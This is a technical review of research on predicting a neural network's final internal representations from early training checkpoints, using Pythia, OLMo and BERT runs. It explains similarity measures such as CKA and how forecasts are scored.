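# Forecasting a neural network's final internal structure from early checkpoints

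## Checkpoints, representations and what counts as a forecast

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts them in many small steps. At each step, the network processes a batch of examples, a formula called the loss measures how wrong its outputs were, and an optimiser changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. For a language model, the loss measures how poorly the network predicted the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, partly so that they can resume after a crash.

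A checkpoint is a working copy of the network. Researchers can load it, run inputs through it and examine its internals, so a series of checkpoints from one run records how the network's internal structure developed. The forecasting question is how much of the finished structure someone could have predicted from the early checkpoints. A developer who could predict that structure a tenth of the way through a run could inspect the run, or abandon it, before paying for the rest.

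A network's "internal structure" can mean which inputs it represents similarly, how many dimensions its activations use, its individual features, its circuits (sets of components that together carry out an identifiable computation), or its weights. There is no reason to expect all of these to settle at the same time, so a claim that "the structure" forms early is hard to assess unless it is clear which one is meant.

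### What a checkpoint contains

Most of the studies concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) gives the standard account of what a layer does. The layer computes an update from the running vector and adds it back in, first through an attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, and then through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training stops. A layer's representation of an input is the vector of activations it produces for that input.

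Papers differ over which vector to compare. Diehl Martinez and colleagues compare the updates that each layer adds, while *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compares the running vector. The choice matters because the running vector at layer 20 includes everything the layers below have contributed, so it could look settled while layer 20's own contribution was still changing.

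A training run starts from random weights and takes its data in a shuffled order. A single random number, the seed, determines both, so two runs of the same code on the same data produce different networks if their seeds differ. Features that are the same under every seed can be predicted from any previous run, so an early checkpoint of the current run is needed only to forecast what varies between runs.

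### The public suites

Few developers publish intermediate checkpoints, so most of the research draws on a handful of public suites. The most used is Pythia (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. It has sixteen models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). Each size was trained once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. Models trained on the same dataset received the data in the same order. Each run lasted 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens, or about 300 billion tokens.

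Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. Eleven of them come before step 1,000, where saving only every thousandth step would have left just the untrained network.

The original Pythia suite has one run per model size and dataset. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs with new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using the same checkpoint schedule. There are now ten runs at each of these sizes, and the new runs provide about 7,000 checkpoints. Nothing comparable exists for the larger Pythia models.

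The other main source is the OLMo series from the Allen Institute for AI. *OLMo* (2024) describes the first release, which includes more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, and tools for identifying the data used at each step. Later runs are much longer. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) puts the first public checkpoint at 1 billion tokens and the end of the main training stage at about 4 trillion. A Pythia run reaches 1 billion tokens at roughly step 477 and has ten checkpoints before then. The older, weaker Pythia models are therefore better for studying the very start of training.

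*Olmo 3* (2025) extends the practice to every stage of development, including the post-training that follows pretraining (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning). This makes "final" ambiguous. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists checkpoints from three successive stages of Olmo 3. The first stage ends at step 1,413,814, and the last listed checkpoints of the other two are at steps 47,600 and 11,921. A study that stops at the end of the first stage therefore compares its early checkpoints with a network that the developers trained further.

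Researchers also rarely use every available checkpoint. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares OLMo-2, OLMo-3, Pythia and two models from the LLM360 project, sampled roughly every 20 billion tokens. That spacing is fine for slow trends, but a change that begins and ends within the first 2 billion tokens falls entirely within the first interval. When a paper reports that something was in place "by step 1,000", it usually means that step 1,000 was the first checkpoint examined where it was present.

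Percentages of training can also mislead when runs differ in length. Two billion tokens are 0.7% of a Pythia run but about 0.05% of OLMo 2's main stage. If a structure forms after a fixed amount of data, it will seem to form much earlier in the longer run only because that run is longer.

### Measuring whether two representations are alike

Comparing activations number by number is not a reliable way to measure how closely an early layer resembles its final form, because a network can carry the same information with its neurons in a different order or along rotated axes. Researchers usually compare the relations between inputs instead, checking whether inputs whose activations were close together at step 10,000 are still close together at step 143,000.

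Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the standard measure of this kind. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it to neural networks. Run $n$ inputs through both checkpoints and put the activations into two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Subtract from each column its mean. Linear CKA is then

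$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ means: square every entry, add them up, take the root. The score runs from 0 to 1. There is an equivalent way to compute it that makes the meaning plainer. For each checkpoint, write down the dot product of every pair of inputs, which gives an $n$ by $n$ table of similarities. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables, once each has become one long vector.

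Rotating either representation or multiplying all its activations by the same number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it along one direction changes the score. Kornblith and colleagues chose this behavior for two reasons. They proved that any measure unchanged by every invertible linear transformation must give the same score to all full-rank representations with at least as many neurons as inputs, which makes it useless for wide layers. They also argued that the relative amount of variation along different directions is meaningful, because networks that start from different random weights end up with similar directions of large variation.

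They aimed their argument at an earlier measure, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, which Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) proposed in *SVCCA*. The method first discards the directions of least variance in each representation, keeping enough to account for a fixed share of the total. It then finds the pair of directions, one from each representation, whose activations correlate best, repeats the search for further pairs uncorrelated with those already found, and averages the correlations. Raghu and colleagues used it for some of the first studies of how layers approach their final form. Later work has mostly moved to CKA.

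The third common measure looks only at each input's immediate surroundings. Let $\mathcal N_k^X(i)$ be the $k$ inputs nearest to input $i$ in one representation and $\mathcal N_k^Y(i)$ the $k$ nearest in the other. The nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share that the two sets have in common:

$$\text{overlap@}k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lvert \mathcal N_k^X(i)\cap \mathcal N_k^Y(i)\rvert}{k}.$$

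Ben-Artzy and Schwartz take the 10 nearest neighbors among 10,000 tokens, measured by cosine similarity. Chance would give an overlap of about 0.001, so even a modest score reflects considerable agreement. Stretching the space along one axis changes the angles between vectors and can change which ones are nearest, so the measure is not invariant to every global linear transformation, although they describe it that way. The overlap also ignores long-range structure. Two representations could arrange their clusters quite differently and still score 1, provided that each input has the same nearest neighbors in both.

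| Change to one representation | Linear CKA | Neighbour overlap (cosine) | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate it, or reorder its neurons | same score | same score | same score |
| Multiply all activations by one number | same score | same score | same score |
| Add one fixed vector to every input | same score | can change | same score |
| Stretch it along some directions | can change | can change | same score, if the same directions survive the cut |

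### A worked example on four inputs

A små example with four inputs shows one consequence of CKA's dependence on size. An early layer has a single feature, with values (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates the first two inputs from the last two. The final layer has this feature and a second one, (1, −1, 1, −1). Both features already average zero across the inputs.

The product of the early feature with the two final features is (4, 0), so the numerator, its squared norm, is 16. The early layer's product with itself is 4. The final layer's product with itself is a two-by-two matrix with 4s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its norm is √32, or 5.66. CKA is therefore 16 / (4 × 5.66) = 0.71, which seems a reasonable score for an early layer that lacks one of the two final features.

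Halving the second feature to (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) changes the diagonal to 4 and 1, lowers the norm to √17, or 4.12, and raises CKA to 0.97. The early layer is unchanged and still contains none of the second feature, but it would look almost finished on a similarity-to-final curve, which plots each checkpoint's similarity to the final checkpoint over training.

If a feature of relative size $s$ is missing, the CKA score is $1/\sqrt{1+s^4}$, which is 0.998 when the feature is a quarter of the size and 0.24 when it is double. Each direction's variance enters the score squared, so the directions with the largest variance strongly dominate it. A high CKA with the final layer is therefore good evidence that the large directions have settled, but very weak evidence that the small ones have.

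Canonical correlation does worse on this example. It averages over the smaller of the two sets of dimensions, which here is the single early feature. The final layer reproduces that feature perfectly, so the score is 1 in both versions. Neighbour overlap with $k=1$ is also 1 when the second feature is half-sized, because each input keeps the same nearest neighbour. It would do better with many inputs, because hundreds of them would share the same value of the first feature, and the second feature would then determine which are nearest.

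Real activations show the same behaviour. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to maximise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. When they maximised CKA, the noise matched the largest direction of the target early and smaller ones only when the score was already high. On one dataset, CKA came close to its maximum while a decoder still recovered the animal's task less well from the optimised data than from the recordings. They found no general threshold for a "good" score. On a single dataset, the score at which most of the task information was present ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the similarity measure.

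This matters particularly for language models because a single direction often accounts for a disproportionate share of the variance in a transformer's representations. Before computing CKA, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz whiten each representation, rescaling it so that all its directions have equal variance. In the example above, whitening would bring the 0.97 back down to 0.71. However, it also gives directions that contain only noise the same weight as the rest.

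Noise can also lower the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that if one of two otherwise identical representations also contains strong, irrelevant noise across many dimensions, their CKA cannot exceed a value on the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $k$ is the number of meaningful dimensions and $P$ the number of inputs. With 10 meaningful dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1. So even when the score is low early in training, the final structure may already be present, hidden by a lot of other activity that later training removes.

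CKA estimates are also subject to sampling error. The usual estimate is too high when there are few inputs and many neurons, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) argues for correcting it. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so the correction cannot be perfect. Comparisons across checkpoints are more reliable when they use the same large set of inputs each time, and differences of a few hundredths are weak evidence of a real change.

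### Convergence findings and forecasts

Diehl Martinez and colleagues computed the CKA between each Pythia checkpoint and the last one. A fifth of the way through training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had a CKA of about 0.8 for its MLP updates and 0.7 for its attention updates, compared with about 0.5 in the two smallest models they tested. They concluded that nearly all layers of the larger models stabilise within the first 20% of training.

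That is a convergence finding, which compares early checkpoints with a final one that is already available. No one could have calculated the 0.8 at step 28,600, because the calculation requires the weights from step 143,000. A forecast describes the final state before anyone has seen it. People easily confuse the two, reading "the layer was 80% similar to its final state by then" as "one could have known its final state by then".

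Every similarity-to-final curve ends at 1 because its last point compares a checkpoint with itself, so some rise toward the end is guaranteed even if nothing has settled. In a random walk through a high-dimensional space, for example, the direction from the start to the current position has a cosine of about 0.45 with the direction from the start to the endpoint a fifth of the way through, and about 0.71 halfway through. These cosines compare positions and are not CKA scores, so they don't give a baseline for any particular study. But they show that random drift can also produce a steady climb to 1. A steep early rise followed by a long flat stretch near the top is better evidence that the structure settled early.

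Convergence findings have a direct use in forecasting. The simplest forecast is that the final structure will equal the current one, $\hat S(T)=S(t)$, where $t$ is the present step and $T$ the last. Weather forecasters call this baseline persistence (tomorrow will be like today), and any more complex method should beat it. The height of a similarity-to-final curve at step $t$ is exactly the score that a persistence forecast made at that step would have earned. The convergence literature therefore contains many scores for persistence forecasts, although nobody actually made those forecasts. Testing whether the scores carry over to a new run requires recording the prediction before the final structure is known.

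Persistence can be a poor forecast even after a network has clearly begun to learn. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Around step 1,000, when answers stop being random, kappa was about 0.5 between a run and its own last checkpoint, but about 0.7 between runs with different seeds at the same step. So the early models shared many answers that they later changed. A model's behavior at step 1,000 may therefore be typical of that stage of training, and weaker evidence of how that particular run will end.

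Extrapolation, the next step up, fits a line or curve to the path so far and continues it. It needs no finished runs and works well when change is smooth and goes in one direction. But in the Pythia model that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tracked, the effective rank of the activations (roughly, the number of dimensions in use) first rises and then falls, so a line fitted to the rising part would wrongly predict a further rise.

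A trained predictor learns from finished cases which early signs go with which outcomes. It can in principle predict outcomes that neither resemble the present state nor continue its trend, but it adds the risk that the finished cases overlap with the ones being predicted. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) used measurements at step 1,000 to predict which features of two Pythia models would belong to a small, long-lived group at step 143,000. They obtained the features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split activations into parts that are each active on few inputs. They tested the predictor on features held out from fitting and, separately, on held-out layers, which guards against plain memorisation. But the features used for fitting came from the same run and were labelled with that run's outcome, and someone at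 step 1,000 of a new run would have no such labels. The result shows that the early measurements contain information about the outcome, but using them to forecast would require applying the fitted predictor to another run.

### Scoring a forecast

When a forecast is a yes or no about each of many items, such as whether a given feature will last, a common score is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen item with the outcome gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen item without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Stecher and colleagues report an AUC of 0.80 for the smaller of their two models, and in their abstract they describe this as telling future members from non-members in 4 cases out of 5.

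This predictor would be hard to act on because long-lived features were rare, about 1.2% of the total. When Stecher and colleagues selected the 37 highest-rated features, the same number as were actually long-lived, only 4 selections were correct. The precision (the share of positive predictions that come true) was 10.8%.

The AUC of 0.80 and the precision of 10.8% are both correct. A base rate of 1.2% with 37 members implies about 3,000 features. An AUC of 0.80 means that the average member ranks above four fifths of the non-members, which leaves about 600 non-members ranked above it, so precision is low. It is still about nine times better than picking at random, which might be enough for deciding which features to look at first but is far too low for predicting which ones will last. Because AUC does not depend on how rare the outcome is, it should be reported with precision and the base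 rate when the outcome is rare.

Forecasts of when an event will happen need different scores. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) gives the most careful definitions so far, worked out on small transformers that learn to copy repeated sequences. An event is the first time a run crosses a fixed performance threshold. The forecaster watches the run and may raise one alarm. The lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the event. An alarm after the event gets no credit, and a run that reaches the event without an alarm counts as a miss.

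Lead time matters because a method can have a high correlation and still give little warning. Across 30 runs that differed only in their seeds, Howe compared two alarms. One went off when a precursor circuit formed, the other when the training loss fell below a threshold chosen with hindsight. Both ranked the runs from earliest to latest almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977, but the circuit alarm gave a median warning of 975 steps and the loss alarm gave 50. Howe calls the loss alarm a nowcast. It ranks the runs so well because it detects the event roughly as it happens. Howe had planned to judge the alarms by rank correlation alone, and reports that choice as a mistake.

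An alarm that always goes off early would have a long lead time, so one also needs to measure the false-alarm rate, which is the share of runs without the event in which the alarm still sounds. Such runs are surprisingly hard to find. A run that merely stopped too soon is weak evidence of a false alarm, because the event may have happened had training continued. Howe therefore created runs in which the event was blocked, for instance by removing all repetition from the training data so that copying could not develop.

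The number of negative runs limits what one can claim about the false-alarm rate. Howe's protocol caps that rate at 5% and requires at least five negative runs on each side of a split. With only five runs, one false alarm is already a rate of 20%, so the rule meets the cap only if it has none. The best version of the rule had no false alarms in 33 negative runs. This is much stronger evidence, but at 95% confidence it is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%.

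Lastly, a forecast should include an estimate of its uncertainty, and that estimate should be accurate. One check is interval coverage, the share of cases in which the outcome falls inside the predicted range. Howe used split-conformal intervals, which are built by making point forecasts for one set of finished runs, choosing a margin wide enough to contain the desired share of the errors, and applying that margin to forecasts for new runs. After calibration on 15 seeds for 90% coverage, the intervals contained the event in all 15 of the other seeds. This result is compatible with any true coverage above about 82%, so it supports the method but doesn't test it precisely. Intervals should also be narrow, since a range that spans the whole run is never wrong. Howe's were 300 steps wide, while the events were spread over 1,750 steps, so the intervals narrowed the timing substantially.

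The strictest test is blind, meaning the forecaster publicly fixes every constant before the test runs exist. Howe did this for several configurations, but with time-stamped entries in the project's own repository rather than an outside registry. Most studies of early checkpoints don't include this step because they use suites whose final checkpoints were already public when the study began.

Howe also argues that the public suites cannot test forecasts for individual seeds, because they contain one run per configuration. PolyPythias, which has ten seeds at each of five sizes, weakens this objection. Ten runs and 154 checkpoints are enough to test forecasts of slow changes reasonably well, such as a layer's drift toward its final form, but the checkpoint spacing makes forecasts of fast events hard to test. In the five Pythia runs that Howe examined, copying appeared at the same checkpoint,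 step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens). In Howe's own 30 runs, the latest event took 1.31 times as long to appear as the earliest. A spread of that size around step 1,000 would be about 300 steps, and Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000.

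## How early layers and neighbourhoods come to resemble their final form

The oldest finding about similarity-to-final curves is that a network's lower layers, those nearest the input, reach their final form before the upper ones. Raghu and colleagues reported this in 2017 after using SVCCA to compare layers during training with layers at the end. They studied two image classifiers, a plain convolutional network and a residual network (ResNet), both trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs.

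They also proposed freezing the layers one after another during training, starting at the bottom, because further training of a layer that has almost reached its final form is mostly wasted. They reported that this saved computation and reduced overfitting. Starting at the bottom saves more computation because backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight contributed to the loss, moves from the output down toward the input and can stop at the lowest layer that is still training. Freezing a middle layer while lower layers are still training saves much less, because backpropagation still has to pass through it.

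Freezing a layer means acting on a persistence forecast, which predicts that the layer would change little with further training. Good final accuracy is weak evidence that the forecast was right, because the frozen layer cannot change and the layers above adapt to its output. The accuracy shows only that the layer was good enough to build on. Testing whether it had settled would require training an unfrozen copy from the same point and measuring how far the layer moved.

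### Pythia's layers at a fifth of training

Diehl Martinez and colleagues found the same order in five Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They ran the last batch of training data through checkpoints of each model and computed each layer's CKA with the final checkpoint. At every size, the lower layers converged faster than the upper ones. The sizes differed mainly in their upper layers, more of which settled early in the larger models. In the smaller models, the upper layers reached their final state only toward the end of training. The scores given earlier for 20% of training, such as 0.7 for attention updates in the largest model, are averages over layers.

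A layer with a CKA of 0.7 can still lack much of its final structure, so "settle" overstates the result. In the four-input example above, a layer that lacked one of two equally large features scored 0.71. In a later part of their analysis, Diehl Martinez and colleagues use an even lower threshold, counting a layer as converging early if its CKA reaches 0.45 within the first 10% of training. Their curves are also coarse, because after step 3,000 they sampled only every 10,000 steps. They had one run per model size, so they could not check whether a second seed would give the same curve.

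Some of the bottom-up order would appear even if the weights of all layers settled at the same pace, because a layer's output depends on its inputs as well as its weights. If the layers below layer 20 are still changing, layer 20's output changes too, and these changes can add up from layer to layer. A similarity-to-final curve cannot separate the effect of a layer's inputs from the effect of its own weights. To separate them, one could give layer 20 of an early checkpoint the inputs that layer 20 receives in the finished network. Any remaining difference between the two layers' outputs would come from their weights.

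### Neighbourhoods at 4% of training

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found this resemblance much earlier in training, in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They compared its checkpoints with its own final state and with Mamba-1.4B, a fully trained language model that has no attention and instead carries information along the text in a compressed state that it updates at each token. By step 5,000, about 4% of the run, Pythia's nearest-neighbour overlap and whitened CKA with Mamba were already high, and about as high as the same checkpoint's similarity to Pythia's final state.

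Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that local neighbourhoods "lock in almost immediately". The comparison with Mamba makes this more convincing than an ordinary similarity-to-final curve would, because nothing forces Pythia to become similar to Mamba. But the same result limits how useful the early checkpoint is as a forecast. At step 5,000, the network resembled its own final state about as much as it resembled a finished network with a different architecture. The structure it had formed by then was therefore mostly structure that both kinds of model end up with, and a forecaster could have found it by examining Mamba before the Pythia run began. Whatever is particular to this run's final state either had not yet formed or was too fine for these measures to detect.

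The pattern held for general web text and for sentences that each express one kind of fact, such as a person's occupation or a country's official language. Similarity was higher within a single kind of fact than across general text, and it levelled off early in both cases.

Two global measures took longer to stabilise, at about 25% of training, or roughly 36,000 steps. These were IsoScore, which measures how evenly the activations spread over the available dimensions, and the share of variance along the single largest direction.

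The difference between 4% and 25% comes partly from how the measures work. Whitened CKA cannot detect a change in how strongly one direction dominates the rest, which is one of the things that took until 25%. Ordinary CKA can detect it, which may also be why Diehl Martinez and colleagues, who did not whiten, found similarity still well below 1 at 20% of training.

The two papers also compare different vectors. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz use the running vector, which still contains the current token's embedding, the vector that the network looked up for that token before the first layer. Two occurrences of the same word can therefore be neighbours regardless of what the layers have learned. The updates that Diehl Martinez and colleagues use don't include this fixed contribution, so one would expect them to settle later.

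### A stricter measure and a later date

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, found a far later date using Pythia models of 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Their method builds a dictionary of activations for each layer from a sample of text. It tries to reconstruct each new activation as a weighted sum of a few activations already in the dictionary. If the error is above a fixed threshold, the method adds the activation to the dictionary and records which token of which text it came from.

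The labels make it possible to compare two networks without aligning their neurons. The Jaccard index is the number of labels that both dictionaries contain divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It is 1 when the dictionaries have identical labels and 0 when they share none.

Leask and colleagues built a dictionary for every layer except the last at intervals of 10,000 training steps, and compared each one with the same layer's dictionary from the final checkpoint. Only the first two layers reached a similarity of 1, and they did so in the last third of training. The other layers did not converge, and just before the end of training, similarity was lower in higher layers.

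The measure gives a late date because it turns small differences into all-or-nothing ones. Suppose a token's reconstruction error is just under the threshold at step 100,000 and just over it at step 143,000. Its activation has barely changed, and CKA would barely change either, but the later dictionary has an extra entry. That entry then helps to reconstruct later tokens, so some of them may no longer be added. The Jaccard index also magnifies differences, since two dictionaries of equal size that share 90% of their entries score only 0.82.

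Another of their experiments suggests that the late date is not entirely noise around a threshold. They took five GPT-2 models that differed in their random initialisation and, for each layer of one model, looked for the most similar layer in another. The dictionaries correctly identified the layer at the same depth 88% of the time for GPT-2 small and 89% for GPT-2 medium, compared with 69% and 61% for CKA and 50% and 44% for SVCCA. So the dictionaries do contain real detail about a layer that CKA misses. It is unclear how much of the late movement is detail of this kind and how much is tokens crossing the threshold. Adding a little random noise to the final checkpoint's activations and rebuilding the dictionary would show how far the index falls when nothing meaningful has changed.

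The disagreement with the CKA results is also smaller than it looks. Leask and colleagues studied only models of up to 410 million parameters, and Diehl Martinez and colleagues also found that models at the small end of their range were still converging slowly late in the run. No one has reported dictionaries for the checkpoints of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, where CKA rose fastest. Both papers report the same order of convergence across layers, which is useful because their measures have little in common.

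### Architecture and optimiser

The bottom-up order is not universal. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, trained image classifiers for up to 4,000 passes over the data and used CKA to compare each layer with itself at many pairs of points in training. They compared a ResNet with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The layers changed at the same points in training in the vision transformer, but not in the ResNet.

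Sharon and Dar attribute the synchrony to skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output and so carry the lower layers' results to the top. Language models also have skip connections, yet Pythia's lower layers settle first. But the conditions are very different. Language models see most of their training text only once or a few times, while Sharon and Dar studied classifiers long after they had fitted every training image. Nobody has shown which difference matters. Anyone who wants to freeze layers early would have to measure the order in which layers settle for their own architecture and data, because the bottom layers don't settle first in a network whose layers all change together.

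The optimiser also affected how sharply the representations changed during training. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves every weight in proportion to its gradient, the ResNet's training fell into clearly separate periods, and representations were similar within each period but different across periods. With Adam, which also rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, the transitions were more gradual. Sharon and Dar relate the periods to the network first learning general patterns, then learning the mislabelled or unusual images, and then changing further after it had fitted everything. However, they placed the boundary between the first two periods by hand while looking at the CKA maps, so it matches the maps partly because of how they chose it.

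Gradual transitions are easier to extrapolate than abrupt ones, which are bad for persistence forecasts (those that assume the current structure will last). A layer can stay nearly the same for hundreds of passes over the data, then move to a different arrangement when the network starts to memorise exceptions. A forecast made during the stable period would look excellent until the layer changed.

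### Why the rise to 1 proves little

A similarity-to-final curve always ends at 1, because its last point compares the final checkpoint with itself. Anyone who saw only the start and end of the curve would therefore think that the layer had converged, even if it had not. In the dictionary results, for example, the upper layers of the small Pythia models still differed from their final state just before the end of the run.

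One control is to compare every Pythia checkpoint with step 70,000 instead of step 143,000. If the network is merely drifting, similarity will peak at step 70,000 and fall on both sides. If the layer settled by step 30,000, similarity will be flat from there to the end. Sharon and Dar's maps contain this control for every reference point at once, with drift appearing as a bright band along the diagonal and a settled period as a bright square. A full map for one Pythia layer would take about 11,800 comparisons between checkpoints that are already public.

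The other control uses a reference from outside the run. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to networks that learn to predict how a simulated environment will change after an action. Each network received its visual input through a different, fixed image encoder. The researchers chose one trained network as the reference and measured the others' nearest-neighbour overlap with it at five points, from the first pass over the data to the tenth.

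Such a curve need not rise, and some did not. Overlap grew clearly in most environments for two networks that used different types of vision transformer encoder from the reference's, but it stayed near its low starting level for the network with a ResNet encoder. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with other references, they left out each reference's comparison with itself. They also looked at later checkpoints, up to about the fiftieth pass, and the scores did not keep rising steadily. Some networks do not converge on the reference at all, which an ordinary similarity-to-final curve could never show.

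For language models, the most informative outside reference would be the final checkpoint of a run with another seed. Suppose a layer at step 30,000 has a CKA of 0.8 with its own final state and 0.75 with the other run's final state. Then most of that 0.8 reflects what the training setup produces under any seed, and only the gap of 0.05 is evidence that the checkpoint predicts its own run. If the second score were 0.4 instead, the early checkpoint would be far more useful for predicting its own run. PolyPythias has the checkpoints needed for this comparison, though only for the smaller models.

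### Where information sits in five runs

How much of the final structure is specific to one training run depends on whether one compares relations between inputs or directions in activation space. CKA ignores rotation, so it measures relations, but a monitoring tool that reads a property off a network's activations needs the directions.

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) followed the directions through training runs of BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in masked words. The runs covered five seeds and two million steps. The earliest public checkpoint after initialisation was at step 20,000, when much of the learning was over, so they repeated early training from the same starting weights and saved 29 more checkpoints per seed.

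Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained linear probes at each checkpoint for nine tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, names or sentiment. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes weighted sums of the activations. Its weights give the directions useful for the task, and these directions span a subspace. The researchers then measured the angles between subspaces from different checkpoints, where 0° means that two subspaces coincide and 90° means that they are perpendicular.

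Most of the improvement in the probes' scores came between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Scores for parts of speech and topics passed 90% of their final level by step 10,000, 0.5% of the way through the run. During this phase the subspaces turned by around 45° from one checkpoint to the next. By the end they had slowed to between 5° and 20° per checkpoint, but they never stopped turning, even for tasks whose scores had long been flat.

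These angles are between neighbouring checkpoints, so they don't show how far a subspace at step 10,000 was from its final position. Small turns can add up. If a direction turns by 10° ten times, each time toward a new and unrelated direction, it ends up about 31° from where it started. With 20° turns, it ends up 57° away. A probe trained on an early checkpoint could therefore work poorly on a later one, even though a new probe trained on the later checkpoint would score as well as the first did originally.

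At the same step, the angles between subspaces from different seeds were always above 80°, which is nearly orthogonal. The five networks may still have organised language similarly, because each starts with its own random axes and nothing in training aligns them with those of another run. Two networks with identical relations between inputs, and so a CKA of 1, could have subspaces 90° apart. The depth at which information for each task was easiest to find varied little between seeds.

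When Müller-Eberstein and colleagues repeated the early training from the same starting weights on slightly different data, the angle between the new and original runs was around 60°, which is still large but clearly smaller than the angle between runs with different seeds. So a previous run can indicate roughly which layer to look in for a property, but the direction within that layer has to come from the run being forecast. An early checkpoint of that run gives a first estimate, which would need updating as training continues.

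### Untrained networks can already score high

A high similarity early in training could also reflect similarity that existed before training began. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models from different developers on 800 reasoning problems. By two measures, training had made the models less alike. The average CKA between pairs of models was 0.612 for the trained models and 0.864 for the same architectures with random weights. Overlap between the five nearest neighbours was 0.435 for the trained models and 0.592 for the untrained ones.

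An untrained language model gives each token a random vector, and random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other. Texts with tokens in common therefore get similar representations, and others get unrelated ones. As a result, the table of similarities that CKA compares is roughly the same for every untrained network, whatever its random numbers are.

The gap depends heavily on the layer. In the layers before a probe could tell whether the model would answer correctly, Usama and Chang found an average CKA of 0.875 between trained models, about the same as the 0.864 between untrained ones. In the layers after that point, the average between trained models was 0.274. Because they compared different models with each other, 0.864 is not the starting point of any similarity-to-final curve, but it is a reason not to assume that such a curve starts at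 zero.

For a single network, the relevant comparison is between step 0 and the final step. Kornblith and colleagues made it in 2019 for a ten-layer convolutional network and, as Sharon and Dar recount, found a CKA slightly above 0.8 for the first layer. If $s_0$ is the untrained network's similarity to the final state and $s_t$ the similarity at step $t$, a fairer measure of progress is

$$\frac{s_t-s_0}{1-s_0}.$$

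A layer whose similarity to its final form rises from 0.8 to 0.9 has covered only half of the remaining distance, although 0.9 looks nearly finished. Lower layers may therefore seem to settle first partly because they start closer to their final form, and the raw curves cannot rule this out. Diehl Martinez and colleagues included step 0 among their checkpoints, so it would be easy to rescale the Pythia curves to account for each layer's starting similarity and check whether lower layers still settle first.

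Probes have the same problem. In the BERT runs, probes on untrained networks already scored above 60% F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) for parts of speech and for coreference, the task of linking words that refer to the same thing. An untrained network gives each word a random but fixed vector, so a probe can memorise which words are usually nouns. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues therefore also measured how many bits it takes to describe the probe and the labels it fails to predict, as a percentage of the bits needed at step 0. By this measure, the encoding of parts of speech kept improving after step 10,000, when F1 had flattened.

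The starting weights can leave traces in the final ones, so a comparison with step 0 also needs a comparison with a second network that has fresh random weights. This separates the traces from what any untrained network would show. Sharon and Dar used both comparisons on the first layer of their ResNet. When they trained with Adam, the layer first moved away from its random starting state and later moved back toward it. After the network had fitted all of its training images, the first layer was more similar to its untrained state than to its state when the network performed best on new images. It was also similar to untrained first layers from other random initialisations, so the similarity was not a trace of one particular starting point.

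The effect appeared only in sufficiently wide convolutional networks. It was absent with SGD and in the vision transformer, and it disappeared when Sharon and Dar effectively turned off Adam's rescaling of steps. For this one layer, the untrained network would have been a better persistence forecast of the late state than the best-performing checkpoint.

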